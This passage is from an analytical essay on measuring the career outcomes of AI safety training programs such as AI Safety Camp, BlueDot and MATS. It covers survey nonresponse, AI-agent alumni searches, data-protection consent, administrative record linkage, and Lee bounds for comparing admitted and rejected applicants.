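Arb preferred the 7.9% figure because people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to answer surveys, so the 16.7% was probably too high. The 1.6% is only the lower worst-case bound (the upper one is 92%). The search covered everyone in three camps, whether or not they wanted to help. Arb chose those camps because they were old enough for careers to have developed and because all three were online, whereas earlier camps met in person and drew people who were already more committed.

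These are good reasons, but the four percentages also measure different things. Survey respondents reported what caused their own career choice. The publication count measures output, and one ordinary machine learning paper is enough to be counted. The 7.9% is Arb's judgment about cause, based on a public record that can't show what someone would have done otherwise. It leaves out anyone who took a safety job that doesn't involve publishing, and probably also experienced machine learning researchers whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety, who might be the most valuable people it influenced. It could also include people who would have found the field without the camp.

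Arb estimated from the 7.9% figure that a similar future camp would convert 5% to 10% of participants, with 70% probability. The standard sampling formula for eight people out of 101 gives almost the same 70% range, about 5% to 11%, so Arb's range allows for chance but hardly at all for mistakes in judging those eight people.

The choice of figure changes a donor's estimate of the cost per new researcher. For a camp of 100 people costing between $60,000 and $300,000, Arb's 5% to 10% gives $6,000 to $60,000, while 1.6% gives roughly $37,000 to $187,000.

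Arb declared a conflict of interest because its two directors are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. The lead investigator worked independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment on the draft. One of the directors was also among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produced. The assessment gives the number of such respondents as five in that passage and four elsewhere. With only 24 answers, a fifth respondent would raise the share from 16.7% to 20.8%.

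None of this makes the search result wrong, and Arb published the 1.6% along with the more flattering figures. Comparing the two sources person by person would also have been useful. If some of the people who called the camp pivotal attended the fourth to sixth camps, Arb could have checked whether its search had picked them out.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact offered 342 people places on its 2022 course on AI alignment, and judged from their application forms that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. In 2024 it searched each person's LinkedIn page, website and blog for signs of safety work, and sent a survey that January. It concluded that 123 people were now working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105. BlueDot gives the share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

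BlueDot doesn't say how it treated people who didn't answer the survey and had no trace online. Since it divided by all 342, it must in effect have counted them as outside the field. This makes the 36% a minimum, provided that all 123 do safety work. If 40 people left no trace, for example, the true share could be anything from 36% to 48%. But a blog post about alignment is weak evidence of a full-time job, so some of the 123 may not work in safety.

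The denominator is everyone BlueDot accepted, which avoids survivorship bias, but some of those people presumably turned down the offer or never showed up. BlueDot calls the 123 "graduates", although it also says that in 2022 it had "no idea" who attended each session. Some of the 123 may have entered the field without doing much of the course.

The figures of 18 and 123 come from different kinds of evidence. BlueDot took the first from forms people filled in before the course, and the second from a search and a survey. The same search in 2022 might have found more than 18 people. The increase of 105 is also only a net change. If three of the original 18 had since left, 108 people would have joined.

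BlueDot found that 85 of the 105 alumni working in AI safety had already wanted to do so when they applied, and that the other 20 had planned something else or had no plans. It believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, though in its conclusion it claims this about all 20. Those 20 are 6% of the people accepted, which is within Arb's range for AI Safety Camp. The two programs recruited differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence. In both programs, though, the share of people whose careers plausibly changed is much smaller than the share who ended up in the field.

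### Clay's 647 profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Talos and Apart. Clay worked from outside the programs and had no cohort lists, so he could include only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. In his preliminary results, around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits.

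Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. Four of the fellowships have published totals that allow a rough check.

| Fellowship | Profiles found | Published total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 446 | 49% |
| ERA | 84 | More than 200 | Under 42% |
| Apart | 52 | 105 | 50% |
| Talos | 62 | 83 | 75% |

Together, the profiles equal about half of the published totals, at the top of Clay's range. The Talos share is the least certain because its total of 83 may not include everyone. Dividing instead by Talos's alumni network of over 100 would give no more than 62%. Clay also counted people still on a fellowship, which makes coverage of former fellows look slightly better than it is.

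If the 80% figure is right, about 518 of the 647 people work in AI safety. If the profiles cover half of all alumni, the share of all alumni working in AI safety could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the others do, to 90%, if all of them do. If the profiles cover only a third, the range is 27% to 93%.

A reader of Clay's post noticed the gap between 218 profiles and 446 MATS alumni and suggested two explanations. People who have left the field may drop MATS from their profiles because their new employers don't recognize it, and senior safety researchers may drop it to avoid messages from strangers. The reader thought the first explanation more likely, which would make the 80% figure too high. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, and half of the missing alumni worked in the field, the true share would be 65%.

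The coding adds more uncertainty. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. When another reader was surprised by the 80%, he replied that he had worked quickly, without a formal definition, and was "eyeballing it a bit". He had classified about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, as working at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He reasonably asks readers to treat the 80% as a rough indication.

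The dataset is more reliable for counting how many fellows do more than one fellowship. Clay found that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other, 80 before the fellowship in question and 72 after it. Among ERA fellows, 20% did another afterwards. A fellow who goes from ERA to GovAI and then to a safety job can appear in both programs' outcome figures, so a donor who adds up the placements of several programs will count some people twice. The real overlap is probably larger, since Clay thinks people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles. A coder also has to decide whether someone halfway through a second fellowship is working in the field or still trying to enter it.

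### The basis of MATS's 80%

MATS gives the same percentage for its own alumni. In a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that 80% of 446 fellows had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety based on our latest statistics", and that about 98% were employed in some capacity. Kidd didn't describe the statistics. The host, who donates to MATS and whose podcast MATS sponsors, didn't ask about them.

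"Permanent" is used loosely here, since Kidd added that some of the 80% are independent researchers living on grants. "Gone on to" is as vague as it is in LASR Labs's figure.

The 80% figure probably doesn't come from MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents out of 446 (28%). The analysis of that survey reports a much higher share at safety organizations. MATS staff have elsewhere mentioned "longitudinal" career data on alumni, so the 80% may come from a database that staff maintain, perhaps partly by looking people up. If so, MATS may know far more about its alumni than its surveys show.

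If the 98% applied to all 446, however, no more than about nine people could be unemployed, studying without a job, or impossible to find, which would be remarkably few for a program that has run since 2021. The 98% seems more likely to be a share of the people MATS has data on, and the same may be true of the 80%.

MATS staff also report that, in the career data, eight alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If that ratio and the 80% describe the same 446 people, about 357 work in safety and 45, or 10%, work in capabilities. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents worked on capabilities. The two sources cover different rounds and dates and may define capabilities work differently. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if alumni in capabilities roles tend to ignore MATS's surveys but appear in the career data anyway.

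Clay was reassured that his 80% matched MATS's figure. But MATS alumni make up a third of his profiles, and both figures may leave out the same people. MATS has the full list of names, so it could test this by comparing alumni who mention MATS on LinkedIn with those who don't, and publishing the share of each group working in AI safety. This would also help show how far to trust other studies that start from profiles.

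### Searching with AI agents

Looking up 500 people by hand takes weeks, but AI agents can now do most of this work. Kairos (2026), which runs the part-time research program SPAR and supports university groups, had an agent go through all its past program data and search for people now in full-time AI safety roles. Staff then checked each person the agent found and confirmed that around 80 worked at organizations they considered focused on AI safety or policy.

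Checking every hit protects Kairos from counting the wrong person or someone whose job doesn't qualify, but it doesn't find people the agent missed. That fits Kairos's description of its count of 80 as conservative, but Kairos doesn't say how many people the agent searched for. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, so the 80 could be a small share of all participants, many of whom have had little time to find a job.

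A program can estimate how many people an agent missed by checking a random sample of the names it rejected. Suppose an agent searches for 2,000 alumni and flags 100 as working in the field, and staff confirm 80. Staff then look up a random 100 of the other 1,900 by hand and find four in the field, which suggests that the agent missed about 76 people, nearly as many as it found. This estimate is rough, but it is more useful to a donor than the 80 alone. With only four cases, the number missed could plausibly be from 30 to 190.

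Survey answers offer another test, since staff can search for people whose jobs they already know. Suppose 50 alumni answer a survey and 30 of them work in AI safety. The search correctly finds 24 of the 30 (80%), and wrongly puts one of the other 20 (5%) in the field. If *t* is the true share for the whole cohort, the search should find a share of 0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*). If it actually finds 40%, then

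$$t = \frac{0.40 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} \approx 47\%$$

This assumes that the search works as well for nonrespondents as for respondents, who may be more visible online. If the search found only 60% of everyone in the field, the true share would be 64%.

In a comment on Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), which presented the audit of 17 programs, Kidd suggested building a database of everyone working in AI safety and charting how they got there. A program could match it against its cohort list to count its alumni in the field without finding everyone's profile. The program would learn little about alumni who had left the field, so it would still need to look up the rest by name.

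LinkedIn's user agreement forbids scraping, so a program that uses an automated agent to search the site may violate it, even if its staff could read the same pages themselves. Staff pages, personal websites and publication lists are usually easier to search, but they cover researchers better than other alumni.

### Consent and Talent Commons

People who post their job on LinkedIn may not expect a program they attended years ago to keep records on them. Under European and British data protection law, a public profile is personal data, so a program needs a legal basis for collecting it. One basis is consent. Another is a *legitimate interest*, in which case the program should write down why it needs the information and why this doesn't override the interests of the people concerned.

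Thomas-Walters points out that information gathered for one purpose can't automatically be used for another. Programs score applicants to choose among them, so using the scores to study careers would require either fresh consent or a documented assessment of legitimate interests. She also recommends replacing names with codes during the analysis and publishing nothing about individuals. For future rounds, she proposes a checkbox on the application form.

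Asking for consent at the application stage also improves accuracy, because applicants don't yet know how their careers will turn out, so their decision can't depend on the result. A program that asks three years later will hear mostly from people who are happy to discuss their jobs, which brings back the nonresponse bias that tracing was supposed to avoid.

Sharing the data increases the risk, because a spreadsheet of names, employers and fellowships could be useful to recruiters and scammers. Clay approves requests for his dataset one person at a time and asks people from outside the major safety organizations to explain what they want it for.

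Kairos is building a shared system called Talent Commons, which it describes as a "consent-first database" of program participants and job applicants. Several organizations in the US are piloting it. People will be able to see everything on their profile, add to it, and opt out at any time. Its main purpose is to help employers and programs find candidates, but Kairos hopes it could also track the impact of training programs.

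Using one database for both recruiting and research can bias the research. Alumni looking for safety jobs have good reason to stay in the database and keep their profiles up to date, but those who have moved to trading firms, for example, have little. If alumni who have left the field opt out more often, those who remain will look more successful than the whole cohort was. Talent Commons could reduce the problem by asking separately for permission to recruit people and permission to study their careers, so that alumni could refuse messages from employers and still be included in the research. Those who opt out of both can still be counted in the denominator, because the number of people who started each round identifies nobody.

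## Linking alumni to administrative records

Tax authorities hold records of where most employed people work. *Record linkage* matches a program's cohort list to records like these, so alumni don't have to reply to a survey or keep a public profile. Chen, the imaginary alumnus at a trading firm, can ignore every email and delete his LinkedIn page, but his employer still reports his pay. Linkage therefore removes survey nonresponse, but it still misses some alumni, either because they can't be matched to a record or because their work leaves no record in the country whose data is used.

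### From a cohort list to a grouped result

The program first sends the record holder identifying details for everyone who started. The most useful detail is a number unique to each person, such as a US Social Security number or a British National Insurance number. *Exact matching* links records that have the same number in both files. It works well unless someone mistyped a digit or never gave the number.

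Without an identification number, the record holder has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. Suppose a tax register covers 40 million people and one in 20,000, or 2,000 people, shares an alumna's birth date. If one in 200 of them has her first name, ten remain. If one person in 5,000 has her surname, the expected number of strangers who match on all three is 0.002, so a matching record is almost certainly hers. But if one in 100 has her surname, the expected number is 0.1, and the record holder should also check her address.

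*Probabilistic matching* expresses this reasoning as a score. A shared rare surname adds more than a shared common one, and a different postcode subtracts only a little, because people move. Staff accept pairs above a chosen score. Raising that threshold misses more true matches, while lowering it lets in more false ones, which record a stranger's job as an alumna's. Both errors tend to lower the count of alumni working in AI safety, since very few strangers work in the field.

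The people who match the records are often separate from those who study the results. In Northern Ireland, according to the statistics agency NISRA, census staff act as a trusted third party. They turn names, birth dates and postcodes into linkage keys and pass the keys to a research support unit. Researchers can publish results only for groups, and must withhold any that describe too few people.

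### The UK's Longitudinal Education Outcomes data

The UK's Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO) data link school, college and university records to tax and benefit records. They cover about 38 million people, according to ADR UK's *Longitudinal Education Outcomes*.

School records contain no National Insurance number, so matching depends on other details. *Technical Report for Education and Labour Market Pathways of Individuals (LEO)* (Anderson and Nelson, 2021) describes five rounds of matching, from the most reliable to the most likely to produce false matches. To allow for spelling mistakes, the procedure can reduce a first name to its initial and a surname to a code for how it sounds. It linked 93% of people who finished compulsory schooling in 2002 and 96% of those who finished in 2007, and the analysis leaves out those it could not link.

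The main outcomes are employment, further study, earnings and the employer's industry. The Department for Education's *Graduate labour market outcomes (LEO)* counts people as in sustained employment if they had paid work on at least one day in each of five months out of the six from October to March. Those without work in March must also have worked in April. In the latest release, 88.3% of graduates were in sustained employment, further study or both five years after their degree.

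Missing data on emigrants is the most important gap for a program with international alumni. Suppose 70 of a British program's 100 alumni still live in the UK, and 56 of those 70 have jobs. The employment rate is 56% if the 30 emigrants are counted as having no job, and 80% if they are excluded. An earlier version of the statistics counted emigrants as having no job, and the Department for Education acknowledged that this understated graduates' success. It now excludes people whose benefit or student loan records show that they are overseas. We can't tell from either method how many of the 30 have jobs, so the worst-case bounds for all 100 alumni are 56%, if none of the emigrants work, and 86%, if all of them do.

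LEO's graduate statistics used to leave out self-employed people too. Anderson and Nelson calculated that including self-assessment tax returns would raise the share of people in employment by six or seven percentage points, but change average earnings by less than £50 a year. The statistics now include anyone who made a profit from self-employment. Those who made a loss still don't count as employed unless they also have a qualifying job.

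The figures also take years to appear. The first outcomes for people who graduated in the 2021–22 academic year are for the 2023–24 tax year, and the Department for Education published them in 2026.

### Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes

The US Census Bureau links colleges' graduation records to a national database of jobs to produce its Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes (PSEO) data. PSEO gives graduates' earnings, and the Bureau's *PSEO Data Expanded to include Employment Flow Statistics* adds the industry and location of their jobs one, five and ten years after graduation.

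Colleges take part in Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes (PSEO) voluntarily. Orr (2025), in *Estimating the Graduate Coverage of Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes*, found that PSEO covered 31% of new degrees and certificates in the latest year of data. Participating colleges are more often large and public, and their graduates are ten percentage points more likely to be white and non-Hispanic than graduates in general. Coverage is still growing, and PSEO included 952 institutions as of February 2026, according to *Census Bureau Announces New Partners for Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes*.

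Hardly any graduates of participating colleges are missing from PSEO. Orr compared PSEO's counts of graduates with those that colleges report to the government, and the median difference was three people, or 2.1%. The missing graduates include foreign students who never earned wages in the US and so have no Social Security number. A safety fellow who visits Berkeley for ten weeks on a foreign grant could be missing for the same reason.

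The jobs data come mainly from wage records that employers file with their states, so they leave out self-employed people and anyone working abroad. State records also omit federal employees. The Census Bureau can fill much of that gap from federal personnel records, but a program that used only one state's records would wrongly conclude that a policy fellow at a federal agency had no job.

PSEO protects individuals with differential privacy, as CTData's *Learn about the Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes (PSEO) Data* explains. This method adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can work out one person's pay. The noise hardly affects a figure for thousands of graduates, but could make a figure for a fellowship of 30 too inaccurate to use.

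### UMETRICS

UMETRICS starts with universities' research payrolls, which list the people paid from grants. *Examining Employment and Earnings Outcomes for Ph.D. Recipients* linked graduate students on these payrolls to their dissertations, and then to their later US employers and earnings in Census Bureau data. It covers people who received doctorates from 2009 to 2011 and their jobs and pay from 2010 to 2012.

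A dissertation gives the year and field of a degree, and the job records describe the employer. Tax forms that name each employer also let researchers separate university posts from jobs in industry. The linked records still leave out emigrants, self-employed people, and students whose university doesn't take part or who were never on a research payroll. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics has linked UMETRICS to an annual census of people who complete research doctorates at US universities, so researchers can compare students on the payrolls with the rest.

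Of the three systems, UMETRICS is closest to what a research fellowship needs, because it combines job records with evidence of what people worked on. A fellowship that pays stipends also has its own payroll, which should include everyone who started and may already contain tax numbers.

### Graduates who answered and graduates who didn't

Linked records can show whether survey respondents have different jobs from nonrespondents. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) made this comparison for a national survey sent nine months after graduation, which had an average response rate of 47% over five rounds. Graduates who were in substantial employment and not studying made up 65% of the population, and the CSO's *Graduate Outcome Survey* (2024) reports that more than 50% of them responded. If the 47% average applies to the same population, this group made up at least 69% of respondents, so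 the survey overstated its share by at least four percentage points.

On these numbers, graduates in work were at least 1.2 times as likely to respond as other graduates. Correcting the 2024 MATS survey for a ratio of 1.2 would lower the share doing alignment work from 78% to about 75%. The real ratio for MATS could well be higher, because alumni doing alignment work have a special tie to the survey's topic that most Irish graduates with jobs lacked.

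Response also varied by job, and graduates working in hotels and restaurants were the least likely to respond. The CSO suggests they may have been reluctant because they were still looking for work in their own field, or may have been on shift when interviewers called. Response was above average among people earning €20,000 to €59,999, so the survey underrepresented both the lowest and the highest earners. An alumni survey could similarly miss both people who never found a safety job and people who left for much better pay.

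The CSO concluded that response rates were high and showed nothing unusual. That conclusion is reasonable for a survey meant to describe a whole country's graduates, but an error of four points would matter more to a donor comparing two fellowships.

Western Washington University found larger differences when it replaced its graduate survey with state wage records. In *Using State Workforce Data to Report Graduate Outcomes*, Bryant (2021) applied both methods to the same graduating classes. The table shows the results for 2014–15.

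| | Survey and LinkedIn | Wage and enrollment records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates covered | 42.7% | 93.4% |
| Employed | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| In further study | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Neither | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Average pay | $38,732 (296 people) | $29,782 (1,945 people) |

The next class had almost the same gap in employment. Average pay was 45% higher in the survey, but that figure came from only 100 people. The two methods gave matching figures for the share in further study, so the survey's main error was missing graduates who were neither working nor studying.

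Nonresponse explains only part of this gap. The university had used LinkedIn to add graduates with jobs to its survey data, but could not add those without jobs this way. Bryant's analysis of the wage records covered only graduates with a permanent address in Washington State, so someone who had moved away but still listed a parent's address there could look jobless. He also raised the employment rate by 14.5% to allow for federal and self-employed workers. Without this adjustment, it would be about 66%. The average pay figure is three months' wages multiplied by four, and it includes part-time jobs.

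Records don't always show that people with jobs are more likely to respond. Sakshaug and Kreuter (2012), in *Assessing the Magnitude of Non-Consent Biases in Linked Survey and Administrative Data*, studied a German survey of people who had recently received unemployment benefits. Only about 26% of the 17,167 people sampled responded, but 30.3% of respondents had jobs, compared with 29.3% of the whole sample, a difference that could be chance. Employed respondents earned about 9% less than all employed people in the sample, so the responses understated pay, where one might expect them to overstate it. Benefit recipients are very different from research fellows, but the result contrasts with the Norwegian lockdown survey, in which participants' jobs and earnings differed substantially from those of nonparticipants.

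Repeated surveys may make nonresponse bias worse. *An evaluation of panel nonresponse and linkage consent bias* (Sakshaug and Huber, 2016) used administrative records to study a German survey of employees over several rounds, and found that the bias grew with time.

The UK could now run a much larger test. The Department for Education has linked answers from the Graduate Outcomes survey to LEO, which allows the comparison Richard Puttock suggested in his comment on Nathwani's article. So far the department has used the link to estimate how meaningful and useful graduates find their jobs. It fills in missing answers by multiple imputation, using traits such as sex, subject and school results. It does not list earnings among these traits, so if people in badly paid jobs are both less satisfied and less likely to respond, the correction could miss much of the bias.

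### What job records reveal about AI safety careers

Job records can show that alumni are employed, what they earn and usually which industry they work in, but not whether their work concerns AI safety. LEO's industry codes describe the employer, so a researcher on a frontier lab's safety team gets the same code as a colleague who makes its models more capable. Independent researchers are even harder to classify, because they might appear in tax data as self-employed or, if they live on grants that aren't taxed as earnings, not appear at all.

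If the record holder agreed, a program could supply a list of safety organizations and ask how many alumni worked for any of them. The count wouldn't reveal anyone's employer. It would miss alumni on safety teams inside large companies and universities, and those whose small organization pays them through another nonprofit, but it would provide a minimum that doesn't depend on alumni replying.

Data on industry and pay could also help a program test for nonresponse bias. If many more nonrespondents than respondents worked in finance, for example, the program would have good reason to think its survey overstated the share of alumni working in AI safety.

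Most programs are too small and too international for this kind of linking. LEO withholds employment and earnings results for groups of fewer than 13 people and rounds counts to the nearest five. Suppose 40 of the 157 alumni from the first four MATS rounds live in the UK, and 18 of them answered the survey. MATS could learn the employment rates of the 18 respondents and the 22 nonrespondents, but not the average pay of, say, the five or six who work in finance. MATS would need separate agreements with other governments to link the 117 alumni elsewhere, and in many countries the group would be too small for any results to be published.

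### Pooling, research identifiers and consent

Programs could get around the size limits by pooling their alumni. If ten programs each have 40 alumni in the UK, a joint analysis would cover up to 400 people, enough to compare respondents with nonrespondents by industry. Linkage would also avoid double-counting fellows who attended more than one program. But the result would describe the ten programs together, so a donor could not use it to choose among them.

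Even after pooling, safety programs would probably need a university or statistics office as a partner to get access to the records. Researchers must apply to use particular LEO tables and variables and then work inside a secure government service, according to TASO's *Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO)*. That does not let them add a list of names. ADR UK's *Scottish Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO)* states explicitly that researchers cannot link the Scottish version to outside data. In the US, PSEO works with colleges and state education systems, and a fellowship that grants no degrees is neither. Western Washington University needed nearly six months to agree on access to its own state's wage records, and even then full results for each class took about 11 months to become available.

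Research identifiers are much easier to use. ORCID gives researchers a free, permanent number that they can attach to their papers and jobs. A program could ask for it on the application form and look up each person's later publications without confusing two people who share a name. ORCID works across borders, and the papers show what someone studies, which tax data don't. However, researchers decide what to make public on their ORCID record, many never update it, and alumni who don't publish papers may not have one. A missing or empty record is therefore weak evidence that someone left the field.

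Asking applicants to consent to linkage would take little effort and keep open the option of using their tax records later. The government could still decline to share them, but without consent the program may be unable to request them at all. Applicants might worry that refusing would hurt their chances, so a program should keep the answers from the people who select participants, or ask only after it has made offers.

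Consent to linkage depends heavily on the question. Sakshaug and Kreuter list consent rates from 24% to 89% across earlier studies. In one US experiment, 40.5% agreed when interviewers asked for a full Social Security number without explaining why, and 24.0% when they did explain. Asking for only the last four digits, with an explanation, raised consent to 50.6%. When interviewers didn't ask for a number and asked only whether people objected, 63.4% allowed the linkage. This last approach had the highest rate, but a European program would have to check whether silence counts as consent for this purpose.

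People who agree to linkage often differ from those who refuse. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (Thurow, 2025) found that consent was related to people's recorded characteristics, so those with linked data were not a random sample. Earlier studies found that consent was related to age, education, income and worries about confidentiality, though the direction often varied between studies.

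Such differences don't always distort the outcomes. Sakshaug and Kreuter had records for everyone in their German survey, including those who refused consent. Of the respondents, 78.4% agreed to linkage. Among those who agreed, 30.6% had jobs, compared with 30.3% of all respondents, and average monthly income differed by less than €2. People who had been hard to survey were about as likely to consent as the rest. Consent differed most clearly by citizenship. The published shares imply that roughly 71% of foreign citizens agreed, compared with 79% of Germans, which could matter for fellowships that recruit internationally.

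Sakshaug and Huber found that consent bias shrank when later survey rounds asked again for consent from people who had refused it. A program could do the same in its alumni surveys, though only with people who still answer them.

Even with high consent, linkage might cover only about half of a cohort. If 80% of alumni agree and 60% of those live in countries whose records the program can use, the program would have data on 48% of its alumni, close to the 46% who answered the 2024 MATS survey. But the two sources would miss different people, since a record can exist for someone who stopped replying years ago. A program that combined both sources and counted each person once could know the employment status of well over half its alumni, though it would still have to look up what many of them work on.

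## Comparing participants with rejected applicants

Even complete data on what alumni are doing wouldn't show how much of it the program caused. If 70% of a fellowship's alumni work in AI safety, and 50% would have done so without the fellowship, its effect is 20 percentage points. Better data on alumni can make the 70% figure more accurate, but it can't show how many of them would have worked in AI safety anyway.

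Programs usually ask alumni to estimate the program's effect themselves. In the 2024 MATS survey, 10% said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 safety programs, thinks people this motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway, so the outcomes MATS reports may reflect whom it selects rather than what the program does. That is plausible, although someone willing to work unpaid may still be unable to find a mentor.

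Comparing participants with applicants who were nearly admitted gives a better idea of what would have happened without the program. None of the audited programs had published such a comparison. ML4Good says it aims to make one for its next cohort.

### Differential attrition

Rejected applicants have less reason than alumni to answer a survey. They got nothing from the program, and the last message they received from it may have been the rejection. Outcomes are therefore missing at different rates in the two groups, which is called *differential attrition*.

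Differential attrition can make a program appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a program admits 100 applicants and rejects 100 similar ones, and 50 people in each group end up working in AI safety. Among those admitted, 80% of the people in the field and 40% of the others answer the survey. That gives 60 responses, 40 of them (67%) from people in the field. Rejected applicants respond at a rate of 40% whether or not they work in the field, so 50% of their responses come from people in the field. The program appears to have an effect of 17 percentage points.

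Nonresponse can also hide a real effect. Suppose 60 of 100 admitted applicants enter the field, but only 40 of 100 rejected applicants do. Admitted applicants respond to the survey at a rate of 80% whatever their job, so the survey correctly estimates that 60% of them entered the field. Among rejected applicants, 60% of those in the field respond, perhaps because they want to show the program it was wrong to reject them, but only 20% of the others do. The survey then finds that 24 of the 36 rejected applicants who responded, or 67%, are in the field, so the program appears to have made people less likely to enter it.

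### Lee bounds

Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate how much differential attrition could matter. Suppose a program tries to trace 100 admitted applicants and 100 near-misses. It finds out what 80 of the admitted applicants do, and 56 of those 80 (70%) work in the field. It finds out what 60 of the near-misses do, and 30 of those 60 (50%) work in the field. The raw difference is 20 percentage points.

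If admission made people easier to observe, 20 of the 80 admitted applicants are in the data only because they got in. They have no counterparts among the 60 near-misses, so the comparison should leave them out. Nobody knows which 20 they are, but the two extreme cases are that all of them work in the field or that none of them does.

| Admitted applicants removed | Remaining in the field | Share | Difference from near-misses |
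|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 | 70% | 20 points |
| 20 who work in the field | 36 of 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 20 who don't | 56 of 60 | 93% | 43 points |

The effect therefore lies between 10 and about 43 points. In general, the share of the better-observed group to remove is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.80} = 25\%$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance between the bounds is usually the gap in observation rates divided by the lower rate. Here that is 20/60, or 33 percentage points. Following up only with alumni can widen the bounds. If staff raised the observed share of admitted applicants from 80% to 90% while the share for near-misses stayed at 60%, the bounds would be 50 points apart, so reminders and payments should go to the near-misses first.

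The bounds rest on two assumptions. One is that admission was as good as random, so that the two groups would have had the same outcomes without the program. This holds if applicants were admitted by lottery, and it may nearly hold under admission by merit for people near the cutoff.

The other assumption is that admission may make some people easier to observe but doesn't make anyone harder to observe. Chen, the imaginary alumnus at a trading firm, breaks this assumption, because he might have answered without embarrassment if the fellowship had rejected him. Lee describes an alternative that doesn't need the assumption, but on these numbers its bounds would be −35 and 75 points, which are wider than the ordinary worst-case bounds of −14 and 46.

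Lee bounds describe only the people who would be observed whether or not they got in, and they don't account for sampling error. With 100 people in each group, the lower bound of 10 points has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the program might have had no effect. Each group would need about 400 people for a lower bound of 10 points to rule that out.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

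Lee's example was the Job Corps, a residential training program for poor young Americans. A randomized study of the program had wage data only for people with jobs, and the program affected who had one. At week 90, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet the bounds on the program's effect on wages were 4.2% and 4.3%, because nearly the same share of each group was working. By the end of the fourth year, the groups' employment rates differed more, but Lee could still reject effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%, while the worst-case bounds ran from −75% to 80%.

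Research quality has the same problem, because it can be measured only for people who stay in research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a large grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the papers by applicants who narrowly missed were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers, over the first five years.

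Part of this could be survivorship bias, since rejection may have driven out the weaker scientists. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share, choosing those whose removal most improved the winners' results. The near-misses were still ahead, which suggests the setback itself may have helped those who stayed.

A safety program could look harmful for the same reason if it compared its alumni's papers with those of rejected applicants still in the field. Whether people are in the field at all is a safer main outcome because it is defined for everyone.

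### The US Graduate Research Fellowship

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a fellowship that pays for up to three years of graduate study. Reviewers place the best applicants in a top group and the next best in a second group. Those in the second group who don't get an offer receive an honorable mention and no money. NSF (2014) published an evaluation by NORC, which surveyed winners and honorable mentions from 1994 to 2011.

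| | Response rate | Completed surveys | Excluded: declined the award | Excluded: no graduate school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows, top group | 78.1% | 3,483 | 259 | 4 |
| Fellows, second group | 80.2% | 3,531 | 139 | 6 |
| Honorable mentions, second group | 75.8% | 3,199 | – | 43 |

The response rates are very close, even though the winners had received tens of thousands of dollars and the other group only an honorable mention. The survey's website and letters called it a "graduate student follow-up study" and did not refer to winners or honorable mentions. NORC also searched for new addresses when mail bounced, and began phoning people after about three months.

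NORC then made three adjustments. It weighted the answers for nonresponse. It estimated the fellowship's effect using only the second group, because the top group was stronger to begin with. Finally, it estimated each person's chance of winning from pre-award information, then weighted people so that the fellows and honorable mentions matched on that estimate. The fellows were more likely to finish a PhD within ten years, and later published more papers and won more grants.

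These adjustments correct only for recorded traits, but the small gap in response rates limits the bias from unrecorded ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, Lee's method turns a 4.4-point gap into bounds about 6 points apart. If his assumptions hold, differential attrition alone couldn't produce a difference larger than that.

The exclusions are more questionable. If the fellowship persuaded some people to go to graduate school, leaving out those who never went hides part of its benefit. In the second group, 43 of the 49 people excluded for this reason were honorable mentions. Leaving out winners who declined the award is also a problem, because NORC couldn't identify the honorable mentions who would have declined it. Recent winners who declined mostly had a better-funded offer, so some of the strongest candidates may have been removed from the winners but not from the honorable mentions. A safety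 program's comparison should include everyone it admitted, even those who turned down the place to take a job.

### Thomas-Walters's threshold proposal

Thomas-Walters suggests avoiding surveys altogether. Many programs score their applicants and admit those above some cutoff. In a *regression discontinuity design*, researchers plot later outcomes against these scores and look for a jump at the cutoff. Outcomes should rise smoothly with ability, so a jump there is evidence that admission affected outcomes.

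The main outcome would be whether an applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and the secondary outcome would be publications. Programs already have the applicants' scores, and staff could look up the outcomes online. If too few applicants scored near the cutoff to estimate a jump in outcomes there, the fallback would be to compare those just above it with those just below.

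The design works only if admission near the cutoff is close to random. As evidence that it is, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and the two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one person's judgment of 60 people, but it suggests that a half-point difference between two applicants means little.

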